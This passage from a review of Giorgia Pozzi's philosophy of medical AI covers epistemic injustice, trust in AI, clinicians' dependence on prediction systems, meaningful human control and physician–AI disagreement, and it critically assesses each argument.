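Pozzi and Durán therefore call for a "flexible epistemology" that can take in ethically relevant information as it arrives. They admit they have not worked out how to formalise it. In the simplest version, the physician would enter "no transfusions" and the system would search the remaining treatments. That would solve the patient's problem, but it suggests a more modest conclusion than theirs. Her values partly determine which treatment is best for her, but not whether the mole is a melanoma or how well chemotherapy works against it. A system that let her values affect its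 answers to those last two questions would be less reliable.

Pozzi and Durán's criticism of Mittelstadt and colleagues also goes too far. Pozzi and Durán say that, on the informativeness account, the physician remains morally justified in giving chemotherapy. But they also say that the account does not address how values should affect explanations, and that omission does not make it permissible to treat a patient who has refused.

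### What would turn reliance into trust?

*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, which grew out of the second chapter of Pozzi's dissertation, surveys the philosophical debate on whether people can trust AI at all. Durán and Pozzi describe it as the first such survey. They divide trust into reliance and an "extra factor". If a car we rely on fails to start on a cold morning, we do not feel betrayed. We may well feel betrayed by a physician who neglects us, because we expect physicians to be competent and also to care about our interests.

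Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted, and either can exist without the other. Zholia Alemi worked as a psychiatrist in Britain for more than 20 years without medical qualifications. Her patients presumably trusted her, but she was not trustworthy. Testimonial injustice is the opposite case, in which a speaker deserves trust but does not get it.

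Computational reliabilism and transparency are rival ways of establishing reliance. Philosophers disagree about whether what trust adds to reliance is goodwill, commitment, or a willingness to do what one has been trusted to do. Hatherley, in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020), argues that AI systems have no goodwill towards us and no motivation to act in our interests. On this view, we rely on someone when we predict what they will do, but trust them when we judge that they ought to do it, and software cannot have obligations. Joanna Bryson adds that trusting AI would be dangerous even if it were possible, because companies could blame their systems and escape liability.

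Durán and Pozzi discuss four ways of defending trust in AI and find a difficulty in each:

| What trust in AI would mean | Their objection |
|---|---|
| The system has a minimal form of agency | Minimal agency may not be enough for responsibility |
| The user relies on the system without continuing to monitor it | People can rely on things without monitoring them too |
| The physician gives the system limited authority, and its makers are obliged to ensure that it works | This may really be trust in the makers |
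| Trust in AI is simply trust in the people behind it | Those people cannot foresee everything a learning system will do |

The survey does not choose between these positions, but concludes that researchers should settle how to establish reliability before they ask about morally loaded trust. In *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026) propose treating trustworthiness as a property of a network of people and technology, in which people still play a fundamental role. This fits medicine well, since a patient who accepts an AI-assisted diagnosis also depends on the physician, the hospital and the developer.

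Much of the disagreement is about how to use the word "trust". Hatherley and those who place the obligation on software's makers agree that software itself can't have obligations. Bryson's worry matters more in practice, because it concerns who must answer for a mistake.

One of the survey's examples also fits poorly with its own theory. Durán and Pozzi describe a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. They say one could call it reliable, but no judge should trust it. By their second indicator, however, it should not count as reliable, because no accepted theory links the curve of a person's mouth to crime. Later in the article, they themselves doubt that we have reason to believe its classifications.

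The survey only touches on how a system affects a physician's trust in a patient, and it leaves trust in institutions for later work.

### Social causes of disease

A machine learning system may reliably find what it was designed to find and still miss why a patient is ill. Pozzi and Durán discuss this problem in *Social Causes and Epistemic (in)Justice in Medical Machine Learning-Mediated Medical Practices* (2024), a chapter in a Routledge handbook on causality. They begin with the causes of disease in general. Black Americans have higher rates of asthma and pneumonia than white Americans, partly because of polluted neighbourhoods, chronic stress and poor access to care. A physician who considers only what is happening in the lungs will miss part of the cause.

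Pozzi and Durán use the idea of socio-markers, which Virginia Ghiara and Federica Russo proposed in 2019. A biomarker, such as a substance in the blood, helps researchers trace the path from an exposure to a disease. A socio-marker does the same for events and conditions in a person's life, such as childhood abuse or the imprisonment of a family member. Studies have linked such experiences to biological signs of inflammation and cancer. Statistics about poverty can show that a group is at greater risk, whereas a socio-marker is meant to help explain how a particular person became ill.

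The argument about injustice concerns where this information comes from. If physicians look only for biological causes, they can get much of what they need from scans and blood tests, and may regard the patient's account of her life as irrelevant. If they also look for social causes, they have to ask her, because she is often the best source and sometimes the only one. In her dissertation's version of the chapter, Pozzi gives the example of fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition that physicians diagnose from what patients tell them because there is no test for it. It affects women more often than men, so many of the patients who most need to be believed are women, whose reports of pain physicians already tend to discount.

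Pozzi and Durán slightly exaggerate the contrast. Physicians looking for a biological cause also ask when the pain began and what makes it worse. But those questions give a patient little chance to say that her housing or her past may have made her ill. Pozzi and Durán accept that looking for social causes would not remove prejudice. They claim only that, other things being equal, it would make physicians less likely to exclude patients' testimony from the start.

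Machine learning can make the exclusion worse. Designers often find biological markers easier to measure than social ones, and they may leave the social ones out or assume that they affect everyone alike. A physician who uses the finished system may not know what is missing. Even if she does, she has no obvious way to tell how the missing information should change the result.

The chapter's main example is an algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. American health systems used it to decide which patients with complex conditions should receive extra care. It estimated need from past health costs, which are easy to measure and look neutral. But Black patients had lower costs partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their need and made them less likely to receive extra care. Among the patients it excluded, Black patients were likely to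 be considerably sicker than white patients.

This is clearly unfair distribution, but less clearly epistemic injustice, which Pozzi elsewhere insists is different from algorithmic bias. Nobody in the example disbelieved a patient. Pozzi and Durán argue that the system left out patients' knowledge of their own circumstances from the start. That is true, but developers could correct the unfair allocation by using a better measure of illness, without asking patients anything. They could even add data on income and housing and still treat patients as mere sources of information. Data on social causes make the system's description of a patient more complete, but she contributes as an informant only if someone also asks her what she knows and lets the answer affect her care.

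## What has she written with others on clinicians, chatbots and human control?

Pozzi offered no remedy in her 2023 article on testimonial injustice. She has since proposed at least the beginnings of one in most of her writing with colleagues other than Durán.

### Dependence in intensive care

In 2020, Hyland and colleagues published a machine learning system that predicts circulatory failure in intensive care patients, so that staff can act early. Suppose the system warns a physician about a patient who looks stable to her. She cannot see how it made its prediction and has no time to collect her own evidence.

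Pozzi and van den Hoven (2023), in *Physicians' Professional Role in Clinical Care*, argue that the physician may be unable to justify ignoring the system's warning. Jeroen van den Hoven, Pozzi's doctoral supervisor, coined the term "artificial epistemic niche" for a workplace where people rely largely on information technology for the knowledge they need to do a task. An intensive care unit that uses such a system is an example. The physician has a moral reason to follow the system, since it is presumably the most advanced help available, and she would need solid independent grounds to depart from it, which she often cannot obtain in the niche. Ignoring the warning would then mean taking a moral risk that she cannot justify at that moment. They conclude that such a physician depends completely on the system and has very little room to think critically or take genuine responsibility.

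Pozzi wrote *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications* (2025) with Stefan Buijsman, another philosopher at Delft, and van den Hoven. They define dependence as harmful when a clinician cannot assess on the spot whether an output is sound and therefore has a moral obligation to comply with it. The definition does not mention error, so a clinician could be harmfully dependent on a system that is always right.

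They propose designing the niche better. In *Dimensions of Algorithmic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, Pozzi (2025) describes one way to do this, in which clinicians monitor the system and reach their own conclusions in parallel. This is hardest where the problem is worst, because physicians who depend completely on the system don't have enough time to reach their own conclusions.

The supposed obligation to comply is also questionable. If the system has a long record of correct warnings, the physician has good reason to follow it, just as she relies on a laboratory test she cannot repeat, and the harm is unclear. If it has no such record, she is not obliged to comply just because it is advanced. Pozzi and her co-authors could answer that even a reliable system fails with some patients, and that a physician who must always comply will never catch those failures. But clinicians often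 dismiss automated alerts because they get so many or the alerts seem irrelevant to the patient, so complete dependence is probably less common than the argument implies.

### Meaningful human control

A physician may be free to reject a system's output and still have little control over how it affects her patients. Philosophers use the term "meaningful human control" for control sufficient to preserve human agency and responsibility. The term comes from debates about automated weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio, now at Eindhoven University of Technology, and van den Hoven proposed an account of it in 2018. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio apply this account to medicine.

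Meaningful human control has two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system, together with the people and rules around it, to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If their values or intentions change, the system's behaviour should change too. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

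Pozzi and Santoni de Sio concentrate on the tracking condition. A system can respond only to reasons that reach it, so the condition fails if a hospital unfairly disregards what patients say. Meaningful human control therefore requires epistemic justice. They return to NarxCare to show how patients' reasons get lost. Staff may rely on the score and never ask the patient for her account, which is epistemic objectification. A patient whom physicians repeatedly disbelieve may lose confidence in her ability to contribute. Another may be able to explain herself but keep quiet because she expects the physician to dismiss her account. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this last reaction testimonial smothering.

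Physicians can lose control as well, because following the score is the legally safe choice. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio point out that legal liability, which should encourage professionals to take responsibility, here encourages them to give it up. They compare this to managers' control of workers on an assembly line, but say that physicians mainly lose the chance to act on their expertise.

They also argue that human control promotes justice. Work on epistemic injustice mostly describes what has gone wrong, whereas the tracking condition gives designers a goal. It also draws their attention to power relations, when they might otherwise think only about the interface and user training.

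As a remedy, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that patients and clinicians should have real power over how a technology is designed and used, because designers who merely consult them may take their information and use it for their own purposes. They also call for long-term research programmes and regulation of the large technology companies, but leave concrete proposals to later research.

Their evidence is weaker than their argument. They still repeat the list of NarxCare inputs that Bamboo Health's 2023 documentation contradicts, and they present Kathryn's guess about her pets' prescriptions as fact. They do cite research in which 20% of patients flagged for apparently shopping around for doctors and pharmacies had cancer, which supports the worry about seriously ill people. But they have no direct evidence from patients that scores make them lose confidence or silence themselves.

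The account also does not settle whose reasons should prevail. A patient may want opioids for her pain while her physician fears an overdose, and a system cannot act on both. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio accept that the relevant reasons depend on the context, but a designer would still need a way to rank them.

### When the physician and the system disagree

Pozzi, Martin Sand of Delft, and Karin Jongsma discuss what physicians should do when their own conclusions disagree with the system's. Their paper appeared in the *American Journal of Bioethics* as a target article, a type of article on which the journal invites commentaries.

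They imagine a 75-year-old who comes to the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the digestive tract. A scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. Such clots can be fatal, but blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, and medical guidelines do not settle whether clots this small need treatment. A system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as human clinicians, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker would prefer to give no medication and monitor the patient closely, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners.

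Pozzi and colleagues find three approaches in the debate. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that, as far as knowledge is concerned, physicians should defer to a superior AI system, though they worry this would make medicine less patient-centred. Guidelines and laws, including the EU's AI Act, call for humans to be able to overrule a system. Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose that when a physician and a system disagree, another physician should give a second opinion.

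| Approach | What Dr Parker would do | Objection from Pozzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Give the full dose | PE-TER lacks what the patient told her, and good performance does not make it an expert |
| Overruling | Monitor without medication | She may discard useful advice, and the guidelines do not say when to overrule |
| Second opinion | Ask a colleague | Treatment may come too late, and the colleague may suggest a third option |

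All three approaches involve looking for an authority. Pozzi and colleagues take their definition from the philosopher Arnon Keren, for whom an authority's word gives others a reason to disregard the rest of their evidence. They think neither physicians nor AI systems should have this status. Going "beyond opposition" means treating the system's output as further evidence. Dr Parker might reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners, which has a lower risk of bleeding. In other cases, a physician might repeat a test, look for more evidence or refer the patient to a specialist.

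The right response depends on whether the physician and the system have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or differ over which risks are acceptable. PE-TER's advice and Dr Parker's are both cautious, but one guards against the clot and the other against bleeding.

Jongsma and Sand had already responded to the second-opinion proposal in *Agree to disagree*, arguing that agreement between physician and system needs scrutiny too. If a physician has to justify a decision only when the system disagrees, nobody will notice the cases in which both are wrong.

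Pozzi and colleagues offer a way of thinking about disagreements but no procedure, because they conclude that the causes vary too much for a standard protocol to be desirable. They criticise the guidelines for not specifying when a physician should overrule a system, but they don't specify this either. Dr Parker also still makes the final decision. The AI Act's rule on overriding protects only that, and it doesn't require physicians to reject every output they disagree with.

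Pozzi and colleagues say that PE-TER bases its advice on a comparison with patients who are stable and otherwise healthy, but this patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding. If PE-TER ignored that, it used the wrong comparison, and Dr Parker should overrule it. A compromise is not necessarily safer either, because a short course still carries some risk of bleeding.

Others doubt that the physician's contribution helps. An article in the medical journal JAMA, covered in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, argues that AI could deliver better care than doctors, even doctors who use AI. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. Pozzi and colleagues consider claims of AI's superiority inflated, but they rely on a 2024 paper, and AI has advanced considerably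 since. If a system were clearly better at reading a scan, giving weight to the physician's reading could make decisions worse. The case for combining their judgments is much stronger when the physician knows something the system does not, such as what the patient has just told her.

Pozzi and Jongsma ask whether a physician should tell the patient when the system disagrees with the physician, but leave the question open. They raise it in the essay they wrote after the 2025 Oxford roundtable, where they discussed the subject with the medical ethicist Dominic Wilkinson and Bartek Papiez, who works on medical image analysis. In their example, a physician suspects a stomach or bowel problem and wants to send a 68-year-old home, while the system warns of a heart condition and advises admission. In the later article, Dr Parker has a duty to tell her patient about the clot, on which she and PE-TER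 agree. It remains unclear whether she must also mention PE-TER's different advice.

### Karim and participatory injustice

In March 2016, the Silicon Valley start-up X2AI launched Karim, an Arabic-language chatbot for Syrian refugees in Lebanon. The company presented it as a "friend" rather than a therapist. It was a version of Tess, a chatbot that supplements human therapy for Americans with anxiety or mild depression, but refugees used Karim without professional supervision. The pilot involved 60 people, mostly men and boys, in a country with more than a million Syrian refugees.

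In *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations* (2025), Pozzi and Michiel De Proost, a bioethicist at Ghent University, argue that chatbots like Karim can cause participatory injustice. They take the idea from Hookway, who imagines a teacher who answers a student's requests for information but doesn't take up questions meant to contribute to the discussion, so the student can learn facts without being able to help the class work anything out. Patients in therapy also need to do more than exchange information, because they question their beliefs, form hypotheses about themselves and try out new ways of thinking. Pozzi and De Proost believe that Karim left little room for this and imposed Western ideas of therapy on people with a different background.

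Pozzi and De Proost propose a remedy called Capability Sensitive Design. The philosopher Naomi Jacobs developed it by combining Value Sensitive Design, which is related to Delft's design for values, with Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities, the things every person should be able to do and be. Pozzi and De Proost treat taking part in inquiry as part of Nussbaum's capability to use the senses, imagine and think. Designers would then ask what might prevent users from exercising that capability. For Karim, the two main obstacles are the assumption that refugees are passive recipients of help and the neglect of cultural differences. Pozzi and De Proost call this a "first modest" step and have not translated it into design requirements.

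Pozzi and De Proost's evidence about Karim is thin. They analyse no conversations with it and quote no refugees who used it. The claim that such chatbots merely push out information comes from an interviewee in another researcher's study, who was speaking about refugee chatbots in general. They suggest that the company may have been prejudiced against refugees' contributions, but they also report that the project hired Syrians to adapt the language to their dialect.

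Most low- and middle-income countries have about one psychiatrist per 100,000 people. Pozzi and De Proost hold that reducing this shortage does not justify creating a new epistemic injustice. But a refugee with no therapist loses no opportunity for inquiry by using a limited chatbot, unless it replaces better help or harms her. Current chatbots can also follow a user's questions and hypotheses at length, so the objection that they only deliver information is now much weaker. The worries about culture and unsupervised use still apply.

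Pozzi and De Proost have also written commentaries on mental health. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and the Potential for Epistemic Injustice* (De Proost and Pozzi, 2023) considers how chatbots might cause Fricker's two forms of injustice. *Machine learning for mental health diagnosis* (Pozzi and De Proost, 2024) discusses contributory injustice, Dotson's term for cases in which people in dominant positions wilfully ignore the concepts others have for their own experience. For example, a diagnostic system built on Western psychiatry may classify a state as an illness when a South African community does not. Pozzi and De Proost recommend that designers actively look for such alternative interpretations. Pozzi is the sole author of a later three-page commentary on chatbots, *AI Psychotherapy and Epistemic Harms* (2026).

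### Distrust of institutions

The survey of trust that Pozzi wrote with Durán does not cover institutions, but in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, De Proost and Pozzi (2024) ask what makes a hospital or health system unworthy of trust. Commentators often ask instead why Black Americans and other disadvantaged groups distrust medical AI, as if those groups were at fault.

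They start from the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trust, in which you trust someone if you believe they have a commitment and rely on them to meet it, and distrust them if you believe they have a commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. If a colleague often gives you her leftover lunch and one day doesn't, you have no reason to distrust her, because she never promised you lunch.

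De Proost and Pozzi change this account in two ways. First, people can distrust an institution and still rely on it, because a sick person may have nowhere else to go. Second, distrust can be justified when an institution lacks a commitment it ought to have, such as caring properly for everyone. They think both points apply to patients with high NarxCare scores, who need the hospital but have reason to doubt that it is committed to treating them justly. Institutional opacity makes this worse because patients may not know who is responsible for a decision or what they could say to change it, and an opaque system adds to their difficulty.

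De Proost and Pozzi's remedy begins with institutions acknowledging the injustices that have given people reason to distrust them. Institutions should then adapt their norms to individual patients and learn to value differences between patients. De Proost and Pozzi do not want hospitals simply to persuade patients to trust them more, since distrust can protect people from further harm. They call their suggestions "first building blocks", and hospitals would still have to work out what to do in practice.

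Hawley herself thought that groups didn't need a distinction between trustworthiness and reliability, and that people could fight injustice in institutions without it. De Proost and Pozzi reply, following Fricker, that institutions can make commitments and betray the people who depend on them. This is convincing for a hospital that promises equal care and doesn't provide it. Their first condition is less convincing as an account of distrustworthiness, because it describes the patient's attitude. A patient can distrust a hospital she relies on even if it deserves her trust, so we can only tell from her reasons whether it does.

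### The 2025 overview and public lectures

In her 2025 overview for a Dutch journal of healthcare ethics, Pozzi distinguishes epistemic injustice from unfair distribution of care and from unequal power between those who make decisions and those affected by them. She discusses more remedies there than in her earlier work, though she says no single solution will fit every case. Medical schools could teach students to question their own authority and to treat an AI result as one piece of information among others. Public claims about AI's accuracy could be more realistic. Generative AI might help patients describe symptoms they struggle to put into words, but Pozzi warns that physicians might then believe the AI's description over the patient's own.

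Some members of the public share her concerns. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, participants worried that people would rely on it too much, and the researchers identified epistemic injustice as a key harm. These findings don't show how often the harms occur.

The Ethox Centre lists Pozzi and Jongsma as the presenters at the Oxford roundtable. 4TU's *Whose Knowledge Counts?* announces a lecture by Pozzi on 11 March, at Ghent University and online, on whether AI could undermine the credibility of both patients and physicians. Specialists in ethics, law and language technology were to respond. Her publications on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, concern AI in medicine and trust, and include no stated position on catastrophic AI risk.
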